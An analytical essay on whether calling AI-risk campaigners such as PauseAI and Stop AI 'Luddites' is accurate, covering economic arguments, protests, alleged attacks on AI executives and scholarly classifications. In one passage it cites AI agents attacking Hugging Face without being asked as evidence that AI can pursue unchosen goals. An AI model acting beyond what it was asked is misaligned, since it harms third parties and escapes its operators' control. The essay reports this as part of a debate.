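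Andreessen also listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of what he called a sixty-year campaign against technology and life. Risk management is an ordinary part of running a bank or an airline, so his list includes people who operate technology as well as people who oppose it. Like ITIF, he said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but a few paragraphs later he attributed those ideas to resentment.

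Andreessen argues that slowing AI development will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". Nick Bostrom also counts the people who die during a delay, but unlike Andreessen, he weighs those deaths against the chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

Andreessen names the pseudonymous @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his movement. Both helped start effective accelerationism, an online movement for unrestricted technological progress, especially in AI, in 2022. Its followers call their opponents "doomers" and "decels", short for decelerationists.

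Taken literally, "decel" and "doomer" are more accurate than "Luddite", because neither implies a dislike of technology in general. A decel wants AI to develop more slowly, which is true of both PauseAI and Amodei. A doomer expects a disaster, which is true of Eliezer Yudkowsky but not of Amodei, who thinks AI can be built safely. In practice, people use both words to dismiss someone. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* applies "AI doomers" to the camp behind the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. It also objects that the letter offered no evidence of an unprecedented existential risk and no analysis of trade-offs. These objections deserve an answer, and they don't depend on the label.

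The word "Luddite" came back in 2026. NPR reported that June that David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, had said on the podcast All-In that the prospect of AI destroying jobs was "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day". He was talking about employment, not extinction. In a Pew survey cited in Northeastern University's *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. That belief may be wrong, but it is too common to be a sign of unusual hostility to technology.

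The computer scientist Andrew Ng avoids the word "Luddite" in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* and writes of an "anti-AI coalition" instead. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He criticises organisations that test messages on the public to find out what will turn people against AI. He cites a large study by a British group, which found that warnings about extinction mostly failed, warnings about warfare and the environment worked better, and warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act.

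Ng suspects that campaigners will now say whatever persuades people, and there is a little evidence for this. According to Transformer, research by Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the British public see AI as a threat, and a PauseAI organiser emphasised them in a speech at the London march in February 2026. But she also mentioned that week's public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which is a simpler explanation for the emphasis. Message testing also measures only how persuasive an argument is, so it can't show whether campaigners believe it.

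The coalition is also very broad. In the same passage, Ng criticises large AI companies that exaggerate the dangers of AI to block free open-source competitors. If the coalition includes both a company that builds frontier AI and the people who protest outside its offices, its members can hardly share an attitude to technology.

### The argument from past false alarms

Most of these names rely on the same argument, which people seldom set out in full:

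1. People feared that earlier technologies, such as electric light, cars and radio, would ruin society.
2. Those fears proved false.
3. AI is one more new technology.
4. Therefore the fear that AI will ruin society is probably false too.

Andreessen came close to making it in an essay that his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He wrote that every new technology that matters "has sparked a moral panic". In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), he called such a panic irrational by nature because it inflates "what may be a legitimate concern" into hysteria. He also conceded, in lines reproduced in bakingpixel's *a16z* (2023), that many new technologies have had bad outcomes. The essay therefore leaves room for a real danger, but he left very little in the manifesto four months later, where he promised to explain to frightened people that "their fears are unwarranted".

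Some of his examples don't help his argument. Fortune (2023) reports that he compared the "anti-A.I. movement" to the Salem witch trials, the rise of Nazism and the Communist revolution in Russia. These are good examples of crowds losing their judgement, but the last two led to millions of deaths, and people were right to be alarmed by them at the time.

According to algon33's *The doomers were right*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has compared fears of AI to old fears about coffee. Scott Alexander replied to a version of this argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, pointing out that people have also worried too little about some things, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. Someone who looks for false alarms will find some whether they make up a tenth of all alarms or nine tenths, so a list of them is little help in judging the next case. Anyone making the argument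 would also have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, and Alexander doubts that anyone has.

He admits that his own side does the same thing. Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is coming, just as the coffee example isn't evidence that superintelligence will be harmless.

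#### What the record of alarms looks like

Regulators and researchers have tried to collect cases more carefully. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covers fourteen hazards that people could have acted on sooner. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896, the first credible warning about asbestos from 1898, and the warning about CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, from 1974. But this list is as one-sided as a list of unfounded fears about coffee, because it includes only warnings that went unheeded.

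For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, including books by critics of regulation, and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They found 88. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and Southern leaf corn blight, a maize disease.

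About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain. A federal research programme found in 1996 that acid rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, though some critics had written that it posed little or no threat to American forests. In another third, scientists had not settled whether the risk was real. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases where a measure had reduced one risk and increased another.

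Four out of 88 understates the number of false alarms. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false, but Hansen and Tickner leave it out of the four because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Some of the unsettled cases may also prove harmless. And some needless restrictions are never identified, since nobody finds out whether a drug that regulators rejected would have been safe. The more useful result is that about a third of the cases that people had offered as needless alarms were real dangers, so such lists are poor evidence that the next alarm is false.

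The Luddites' own history also weakens the argument, because the croppers were right about their own trade. algon33's typical sceptic lists the claim that machines would put textile workers out of work among failed prophecies. The Luddites are therefore a poor example for people who use "Luddite" to mean someone who raises a false alarm.

#### Is AI like the earlier technologies?

Even a fair count of past alarms would help us judge AI only if AI resembles the technologies counted. Steven Vallas, a sociologist quoted by Northeastern University, says that technologies that meet resistance at first often become "more convivial" once people adopt them. Microwaves and supermarket self-checkouts met some resistance when they were new, and the early internet seemed baffling until companies made it easier to use. In cases like these, people get used to the technology, and its makers have time to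 fix its problems.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence would allow no second attempt, we can learn little about it from the good record of older technologies, which was built on trial and error. Because the two sides dispute that claim, neither can settle it by listing old technologies. Campaigners have to explain why AI is different, since people surely thought some earlier inventions were different too. Their best reason is that AI systems can pursue goals their makers did not choose, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to.

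Every past warning that a technology would wipe out humanity has been false. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record a warning that came true.

Suppose, though, that the argument works, and that 19 out of 20 alarms about new technology have been false. The fear of AI would then have about a 5% chance of being correct. The figure for extinction should be lower, because most of the alarms that came true were about much smaller harms. This would be a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disaster is close to certain. A precautionary campaigner could accept this estimate, because a disaster that probably won't happen can still be likely enough to justify acting against it.

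Ng makes a better argument from history, because he looks at the harm fear can do. He says that exaggerated worries about nuclear power, which oil companies encouraged, held back reactor construction and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution, though he gives no source for the number. His argument holds even if the fear of AI has some basis, as long as acting on it would do serious harm, so supporters of a pause have to answer it. Andreessen agrees with him about nuclear power and calls the failure to build more of it perhaps the worst mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

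### Jobs and the "Luddite fallacy"

Economists use the term "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labour-saving technology causes lasting unemployment across a whole economy. They consider it a mistake because a machine that makes goods more cheaply leaves customers or owners with more money to spend on other things, so other employers need more workers. Wladawsky-Berger expects AI to move workers between jobs on about the same scale as the shifts out of farming in the early twentieth century and out of manufacturing in recent decades.

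Andreessen makes the stronger claim that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is the principle that someone worse than others at every task can still gain from trade by doing the task where the gap is smallest. The principle doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If an AI system could do an hour of any kind of work for one dollar, few employers would pay a person much more than a dollar an hour. Earlier machines always left plenty of work that only people could do, so we can't infer from three centuries of rising wages what would happen if no such work were left.

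The original Luddites did not commit the fallacy, because they feared for their own trades rather than for total employment. ACM Ubiquity quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who thinks it is far from clear that typical workers gained anything early in the Industrial Revolution.

If Friedberg is right about jobs, he has answered much of the labour case against AI but hardly any of the precautionary case, which concerns loss of control. The Luddite fallacy is a mistake about whether displaced workers will find new jobs. PauseAI's main fear is that an AI system will not do what people intend, and AI could escape control even after a decade of creating millions of jobs.

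### Refusing the name and claiming it

In its *FAQ*, PauseAI answers the question "Aren't you just scared of changes and new technology?" by saying that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists. Many work in AI development or love gadgets, and many had been excited about what AI could do for humanity, so they found it hard to accept that AI might be an existential risk.

The group cites no survey of its members, and it has an obvious reason to describe them this way. But the description fits its main demand, which would leave almost all existing AI legal. It also fits some of the people who turn up. At the London march, Callum Burns-Curd told Transformer that he was "not a luddite". He doubted that present AI models could cause a catastrophe, but he worried about being turned into a paperclip, as in Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and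 uses up everything, including people.

The claim that someone can be for technology and against frontier AI faces a more serious objection. In some economists' growth models, AI able to replace human labour could speed up growth tenfold or more. Most new inventions would then come from AI, so supporting all technology except AI would be like supporting all technology except electricity in 1880. On this view, PauseAI's members may be sincere techno-optimists and still be asking for something close to a halt to technological progress.

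The comparison goes too far for the pause that PauseAI describes, because people could still find new uses for existing systems and develop narrow ones, which alone might raise growth considerably. It is stronger against a halt lasting decades, or against PauseAI's suggestion that governments consider slowing progress in computer hardware. In any case, the comparison is an argument about the downsides of a pause. Atkinson made the same kind of argument about Musk without claiming that Musk disliked technology.

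Some people reject the name although they agree with much of what labour neo-Luddites say. In May 2026 Senator Chris Murphy told graduates at Wesleyan University to resist efficiency, and complained that the economy rewards companies for efficient profit-making and not for how they treat their workers. He then added, "I'm not a Luddite." A denial like this is better evidence of the word's reputation than of the speaker's views. Andi Zeisler, who described the speech in Salon that July, took the denial as proof of how well a long smear campaign had worked.

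Others want to repair that reputation. Brian Merchant calls himself a Luddite and told NPR that a Luddite asks how a technology will affect the way people work and live, not only whether it will make somebody a lot of money. Brookings, a mainstream Washington think tank that accepts donations from Google and Microsoft, published *We should all be Luddites* in 2025. The piece defines Luddites as people who won't let companies alone decide how society uses a new technology. It recommends rules on when employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decisions, but it does not ask for a pause.

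In June 2026 anonymous activists in New York held a series of events free of social media called "Summer of Ludd". Students have been forming Luddite clubs on American campuses, and the Wall Street Journal declared a "Hot Luddite Summer". Many of these young people worry about what phones and social media do to their attention and mental health, so they use the name for a personal refusal of these technologies that has little to do with wages or extinction.

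People who call themselves Luddites today are in one respect returning to the word's original use. Kevin Binfield, the editor of the Luddites' writings, told NPR that the machine-breakers first used "Luddite" as a name for themselves or as praise, and that the authorities then took it over. Merchant says that business interests soon found it useful as an insult. Vallas likewise calls "Luddism" a cudgel used against critics of technology. That description is fair today, but the word was little used before about 1990, so the smear was probably less continuous than Merchant and Zeisler suggest.

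Labour critics can embrace the name "Luddite" because their argument is openly about whose interests a machine serves. They side with workers and don't need to look neutral. The Luddites give them a historical example of skilled people who understood a machine very well and still had good reason to fight how employers used it.

Precautionary campaigners, by contrast, need governments and scientists to believe a claim about AI. If someone objects to every new technology, others learn nothing about AI from that person's objection to it. A warning from people who usually welcome new technology is much more persuasive. This is why PauseAI mentions its members' gadgets, and why accepting the name "Luddite" would damage its case even if historians agreed that the Luddites had been treated unfairly.

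"Luddite" also doesn't describe their argument, which is about a harm that has not happened yet. Many people still associate the word first with hammers and burning mills. PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that protest does not backfire unless it is violent, so it has a practical reason to avoid the name.

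## Protest, sabotage and violence

Most people remember the Luddites for breaking machines. Defining Luddism by that tactic would exclude PauseAI, which rejects law-breaking, and include anyone who attacks an AI company, whatever their reasons. The definition would not sort movements by their aims, since opponents of AI with similar aims have used very different tactics, and people with quite different aims have used the same ones.

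### Lawful protest, blockades and a hunger strike

Much opposition to AI is lawful. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or regulate AI, through complaints, lawsuits, boycotts and public protests. British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that graded their A-levels, and activists blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri. Success was often partial or reversible. The study can't be used to estimate how rare violence is, because the researchers found their cases by searching for words such as "petition", "lawsuit" and "strike".

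PauseAI's protesters stand outside offices and make speeches. The group considers property damage a form of violence, and it forbids its volunteers to trespass or block a company's gates.

In February 2025 police arrested Stop AI protesters for locking the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*. Guido Reichstadter, a Stop AI founder, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters that year. In December he was in jail, accused of defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, adds that in 2022 he had chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Because he had used similar methods for a cause unrelated to technology, we can infer little from them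 about his view of technology.

*Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* justifies the blockades by putting the risk of extinction from AGI above 99%. It argues that nobody can test an AGI before one exists, that no mathematical model could capture how a self-modifying system will affect the world, and that complex systems eventually fail. The first two points show at most that nobody can rule out disaster, which is a reason for precaution. An estimate as high as 99% therefore depends on the third point, but most failures of complex machines are limited and repairable.

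### A threat and two attacks

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other founder, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Kirchner had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, during an argument in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. He then disappeared, and was still missing the following April.

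Kirchner's motives seem to have gone beyond fear of extinction. In a 2024 press release, which *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* quotes without naming him, he said he would find life "not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs, an objection that would apply even if AI were proven safe.

In the first of the two attacks, on 7 April 2026, someone reportedly fired into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "no data centers". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that there were 13 shots and that Gibson had supported a data-centre project. Duffy's CNN report from that month, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, names no suspect. The note gave no reason, and many people oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to AI.

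Duffy also mentions vandalism of robotaxis and delivery robots. These attacks are probably the closest modern acts to the machine-breaking of 1812, since they damage the machine itself, but we don't know why the attackers did it, so we can't say whether they share anything else with the croppers.

Three days after the Indianapolis shooting, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate alight. Nobody was injured. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning, and prosecutors say he had threatened to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). He also faces federal charges.

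The best evidence of motive is a document that police say he was carrying. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the FBI's sworn account, describes it as a three-part text that advocated killing, listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and discussed "our impending extinction". If he wrote it, his main concern was catastrophe, not wages or modern technology in general.

His online posts mostly point the same way. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes him on "a race to the grave", but also on "the end of human intellectual dominance", which a person could resent even if AI were safe. His alias, "Butlerian Jihadist", refers to the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. It may suggest a wider hostility to AI, but a name borrowed from science fiction is weak evidence of his beliefs.

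Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, gives a different explanation, saying that he was suffering from acute psychosis and is now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). She calls the case a "property crime, at best" in WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026). In the same article, the district attorney replies that it was a targeted attack on Altman. Illness and a sincere fear of AI could both have played a part. No court had weighed the two accounts by July, when a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

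Federal prosecutors said after the attack that they would treat it as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Someone might attack an executive out of fear or anger without any such plan. Police were also looking into whether he had help, and in June they reportedly wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

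### The suspect's links to PauseAI and Stop AI

The FBI's affidavit names no activist group. Moreno-Gama had, however, spent time in the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and gave him a warning. The group says that he held no role and attended no events. It banned him after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages, then stopped because investigators might need them. In a December 2025 post that Goldman quotes, he wrote that it was "time to actually act", words that many peaceful campaigners could also have used.

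Stop AI says that he introduced himself on its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would. Both groups have an interest in distancing themselves from him, but their accounts are specific enough for investigators to check against the messages.

PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence. PauseAI had earlier argued on practical grounds that violent protest backfires. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls the attacks on Altman "morally wrong" and says that PauseAI would reject personal attacks even if they helped its cause. Stop AI's current leaders say they are committed to non-violence "in both actions and statements". They say the group removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 after what it called "provocative statements regarding violence", as quoted by Duffy. The two groups still disagree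 about blockades, which break the law without hurting anyone.

### CLODO and Kaczynski

Attacks on the computer industry are much older than the campaign for an AI pause. Between 1980 and 1983, a French group called CLODO (roughly, "Committee for Liquidation or Subversion of Computers") bombed, burned or vandalised the offices of computer companies and a government computer centre, mostly around Toulouse. The bombing of the government centre in January 1983 caused about 30 million francs of damage. Nobody was seriously hurt in the attacks, which the newspaper *Libération* called "terrorism without terror". Police never identified the group's members.

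CLODO's members said they worked in data processing. They objected to computers as tools for keeping files on people, controlling them and raising employers' profits. In October 1983 they set fire to the offices of Sperry, an American computer maker, in protest at the US invasion of Grenada.

Researchers have called CLODO neo-Luddite, but it does not fit neatly into either neo-Luddite tradition. Its complaints about surveillance and work were close to those of labour neo-Luddites. It also claimed that computers were "perverted at their very origin", a view closer to Jerry Mander's. Yet the group did not think society could go back to a time before computers, and it did not consider its members machine-breakers in that sense.

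Ted Kaczynski wanted to return to life before industrial technology. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 others. His targets included university scientists, airlines, the owner of a computer shop and a timber lobbyist. He offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published his essay, and the Washington Post printed it in September 1995. In the essay he wrote that he had needed to kill people to get the public's attention.

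CLODO and Kaczynski both used bombs, but CLODO wanted to stop governments and employers from using computers to dominate people, while Kaczynski wanted industrial society to collapse. Kirkpatrick Sale shared many of Kaczynski's views but rejected violence. Classifying the three by their methods would group Kaczynski with CLODO and separate him from Sale, whose ideas were closer to his.

### Anti-technology extremism

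Extremism researchers class Kaczynski as an anti-technology extremist. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, wrote *Stop the Machines: The Rise of Anti-Technology Extremism* (2025). After the attack on Altman's home, he told Goldman that groups that want to eradicate technology violently are clearly distinct from groups that want regulation or a pause. By that distinction, an anti-technology extremist has both a sweeping aim and violent means, so PauseAI does not qualify. Lubrano thinks the two are easy to conflate because both warn about AI.

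He also explains why AI matters so much to extremists. Like Kaczynski, they see technology as a single system, and AI seems to combine everything they fear because armies, employers and police can all use it.

Several cases meet only one of Lubrano's two conditions:

| Case | What they want or wanted to end | Means | Aim of eradicating technology? | Violence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful AI, until its conditions hold | Lawful protest and lobbying | No | No |
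| Stop AI | Smarter-than-human AI, permanently | Protest and blockades | No | No; it disowns Kirchner |
| Anti-Tech Resistance | Industrial technology | Open campaigning and disrupted events | Yes | It describes itself as acting in the open |
| CLODO | Domination through computers | Arson, bombing and vandalism | Doubtful | Yes, against property |
| Kaczynski | Industrial society | Bombs sent or left to kill | Yes | Yes |
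| Attack on Altman's home, as alleged | Companies' development of AI | Firebomb and threats | No sign of it in the affidavit | Yes |

If the allegations are true, the attack on Altman was extremist in its means but not anti-technology in Lubrano's sense. Calling it neo-Luddite would wrongly suggest that the attacker hated machines in general, and "precautionary" would be just as misleading if people took it to mean that the attack was cautious. The fear of extinction and the decision to use violence need separate descriptions.

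Goldman reports that Lubrano traces anti-technology activism and extremism back as far as the Luddites, but he also told her that "The Luddites were not against technology". If that is right, the Luddites were violent without being anti-technology extremists.

### Do predictions of extinction encourage violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks campaigners share responsibility for the attack. She accepts that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has never advocated violence. But she argues that when Eliezer Yudkowsky and others keep insisting that extinction is imminent, young and anxious followers can become radicalised without anyone telling them to attack. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) similarly argues that apocalyptic language may now be "dangerous in itself". Some people in Silicon Valley went further and accused AI's critics of inspiring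 political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

The charge has some logic. A person who is 99% sure that a few executives are about to kill everyone could come to see killing them as self-defence, while someone who puts the risk at 5% has much less reason to. If the charge is right, it counts most against people who say that disaster is nearly certain, and much less against those who make the precautionary argument.

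Violence would not be a sensible way to stop AI even if catastrophe were nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence would be fatal whoever built it, so attacking one company's chief executive would not remove the danger. *You can't trust violence*, by an advocate of reducing AI risk, adds that attacks would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Attacks would also push governments to treat AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international agreement harder. But someone in a mental health crisis may not reason this way, and Weiss-Blatt worries most about followers in that state.

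The evidence that warnings cause violence is weak so far, consisting mainly of one defendant whose lawyer says he was psychotic and one man who disappeared after an alleged threat. Many other people have heard the same predictions without attacking anyone. The heads of AI companies have given similar warnings, so anyone who blames campaigners for talking about extinction has to explain why the executives are not also to blame. PauseAI quotes Altman as saying that a mistake could mean "lights out for all of us". SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reports that after the attack on his house, Altman wrote that fear of AI was "justified".

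OpenAI staff disagreed about how to respond. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and to suggesting that they should keep quiet. He softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks.

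PauseAI replies that organised, peaceful movements make violence less likely, because frightened people would otherwise act alone, with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, but the case of Moreno-Gama gives it little support. He had access to PauseAI's community for about two years, and Stop AI's moderators told him that talk of violence was forbidden. If the charges are true, neither was enough to stop him. We can't know how many other people peaceful groups have talked out of violence.

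Lubrano agrees that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these groups. He thinks ignoring people's concerns causes resentment and can push a few towards extremes. The Luddites, who turned to force after their petitions failed, are a fair example. But employers could satisfy the framework knitters with money, while no single company could satisfy someone who wants the whole world to stop building advanced AI.

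Researchers and campaigners also disagree about whether violence would damage the movement. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told Duffy that movements often produce a radical fringe whose outbursts can make the moderates look more credible. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, fears that attacks will damage the reputation of a peaceful movement. If McAdam is right, PauseAI could benefit from violence it condemns, and its moral objection to violence would then matter more than its practical one.

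## How scholars classify these movements

Two Turkish researchers, Barman and Çakın, compared what eight campaign groups publish about themselves with six principles of neo-Luddism and concluded that the groups' statements fit the principles. A communication journal at Ankara University accepted their article, *Neo-Ludist Hareket Perspektifinden Yapay Zekâya Yönelik Aktivist ve Düzenleyici Reform Hareketlerinin Analizi*, in November 2025. Other scholars classify the same groups differently, and one much-debated thesis places many of the people who warn about AI in a tradition that is enthusiastic about technology.

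### Eight organisations and six principles

Barman and Çakın first searched Google for "artificial intelligence activism" and found four groups. They took two more search phrases, "no AI movements" and "anti artificial intelligence activism", from newspaper descriptions of those groups, which brought the total to ten. They dropped two groups that used AI tools in their own activism, leaving eight.

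| Organisation | Main work, according to the study | Coded as raising job losses? | Verdict on its approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Policy, autonomous weapons, climate | No | Moderate |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Workers' rights, human rights | Yes | Moderate |
| Open Community for Ethics in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems | AI ethics | No | Moderate |
| Center for AI Safety | Information security, autonomous weapons | No | Moderate |
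| Writers Guild of America | Workers' rights | Yes | Radical |
| Future of Life Institute | Information security, human rights | Yes | Radical |
| Stop Killer Robots | Autonomous weapons, human rights | No | Radical |
| PauseAI | Intellectual property, human rights | Yes | Radical |

They took their six principles from Chellis Glendinning's manifesto, Steven Jones's history, Brian Merchant's book and a 2006 essay by Nicholas Hunt-Bull on why he does not love robots. In their account, neo-Luddites:

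1. question whether technological development amounts to progress
2. want humans to stay in control of technology
3. demand respect for human dignity and human nature
4. warn of the dangers of AI and automation
5. seek economic justice
6. oppose the use of technology for capitalist interests

The list combines the anti-industrial and labour traditions.

Each author drew up a coding scheme from these principles. Two outside researchers reviewed the schemes, and all four then agreed on a final version. The authors report high consistency but give no figure for it. They applied the scheme to open letters, action plans and blog posts on the groups' English-language websites.

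They found two main themes. The first is concern about AI, which covers information security, job losses and threats to life. The second is accountability, which covers who causes the problems, who should solve them and how. Every group except the Writers Guild raised information security, which here includes disinformation and the use of artists' work without permission. The same seven groups raised threats to life, mainly from autonomous or biological weapons.

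Barman and Çakın call four groups radical because they protest in person or tell the authorities exactly what to do, such as halt a kind of AI development or ban autonomous weapons. These groups also use bleaker words, including "apocalypse". The moderate groups present bad outcomes as possibilities and prefer research, public education and regulation.

### What the study can show

This test would have been hard for any of the eight groups to fail. The authors built their codes from neo-Luddite principles, then used those codes to check whether the groups' statements fitted the principles. The scheme has no code for enthusiasm about technology, so PauseAI's claim that most of its members are techno-optimists could not count against the label. Researchers often take their categories from a theory, which is fine, but they need to include some texts that might not fit.

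The principles are also very broad. Anyone who warns about AI meets the fourth, including Dario Amodei, whose company builds AI. Under them, a network that works on ethical standards for AI belongs to the same tradition as people who want to dismantle the computer industry. The Writers Guild objects only to job losses, but Barman and Çakın match that complaint to five of the six principles.

The first principle, doubt about whether technological development is progress, is the only one they never match to anything. Of the six, it comes closest to distinguishing Glendinning's position from an ordinary regulator's. A study that found only the other five principles in these groups could just as well have concluded that the groups are not neo-Luddite in her sense.

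The sample is also a problem because two of the three search phrases came from press descriptions of these groups, so the search favoured organisations that journalists already saw as opponents of AI. The study also had no comparison group. If the researchers had coded the websites of Anti-Tech Resistance and an AI company as well, readers could see whether the principles distinguish the sampled groups from either one.

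Some results differ between the article's abstract and its body. According to the abstract, seven groups blame companies for the problems and one blames both companies and the state. In the body, six blame companies, PauseAI blames both, and the Writers Guild blames nobody. The abstract also lists seven groups that look to the state for a solution and one that looks to companies, but in the body the Future of Life Institute looks to both the state and companies.

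Some judgements about individual groups are also questionable. The authors call the Writers Guild's approach radical, but their coding table has no entry for its plan. They illustrate the moderate approach with PauseAI's description of its members as volunteers who inform the public and talk to decision-makers, but shortly afterwards class PauseAI as radical. They do not list job losses among the Center for AI Safety's concerns, although they quote its warning of mass unemployment under another heading.

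Barman and Çakın say early on that they aim only to see how far each group is compatible with neo-Luddism, not to define any group as neo-Luddite. They also observe that the radical groups do not oppose all AI. Yet they conclude that these movements carry on the neo-Luddite tradition and are a digital-age example of the Luddites themselves. Their evidence supports the smaller claim that organisations with very different aims share a distrust of technology companies and mostly want governments to act. These similarities help to explain how PauseAI and Pull the Plug could march together in London.

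### Safety and ethics

Many researchers divide the field by the kind of harm people worry about. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the AI safety community has concentrated on making systems robust, aligning them with human intentions and avoiding long-term existential risk, while the AI ethics community has concentrated on fairness, accountability, transparency and immediate effects on society.

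The difference shows up in the words researchers use. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared a collection of papers from each field. Algorithmic bias and fairness were typical topics in the ethics papers, which also discussed working conditions and the environment much more. Only the safety papers used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. The comparison also found problems that both fields study, and both of these papers recommend that the two communities work together more.

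In Barman and Çakın's sample, PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety belong to the safety community, and the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute to the ethics community. Stop Killer Robots belongs to both, since part of its case against autonomous weapons is that facial recognition often fails on women and people with darker skin. The Writers Guild is not really part of either, though its complaint is closer to ethics.

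This scheme captures a real disagreement that the neo-Luddite label hides. But it sorts people by subject, and two people who study the same harm can want opposite responses to it. Someone in the ethics camp might want a permanent ban on police use of facial recognition, while someone in the safety camp might only want better testing. We can infer little from a person's camp about whether they would halt anything, and almost nothing about what they think of technology in general.

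The boundary of "AI safety" also depends on who defines the term. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against reserving "safety" for catastrophes that future systems might cause, because such a narrow definition would exclude experts on present harms from political discussions and might let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), which used language models to sort research papers into the two fields, acknowledges the same difficulty. Its definitions put most work on social bias under ethics, so its finding that research on race counts as ethics is "partly true by construction". The paper's argument does not rest on that finding. Barman and Çakın's conclusion needed a similar warning.

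### Contestation and resistance

Another approach is to classify people by what they do, regardless of what they believe. Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases of what they call contestation and found four kinds of contester: affected individuals, public-interest groups, groups of workers or professionals, and regulators who lack the power to enforce their decisions. Companies and governments responded in six ways, including denying harm, avoiding scrutiny, and making concessions to buy time.

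The 43 cases include the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and the hunger strike outside Anthropic. In this scheme, a pause campaign is a public-interest group that acts for a whole population against a harm that is widespread and hard to blame on anyone. That puts it at a disadvantage, since outcomes depended partly on whether people could identify the harm and who had caused it. Campaigners who warn of a future extinction cannot show the harm in the way that British students could show the grades an algorithm had given them.

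The framework knitters of 1811 would also qualify as contesters, because they made specific demands of particular hosiers. Pi and colleagues exclude manifestos that make no demand of an identifiable opponent, so Glendinning's would not qualify. The scheme can therefore show that PauseAI behaves like the knitters, but not that it shares their reasons.

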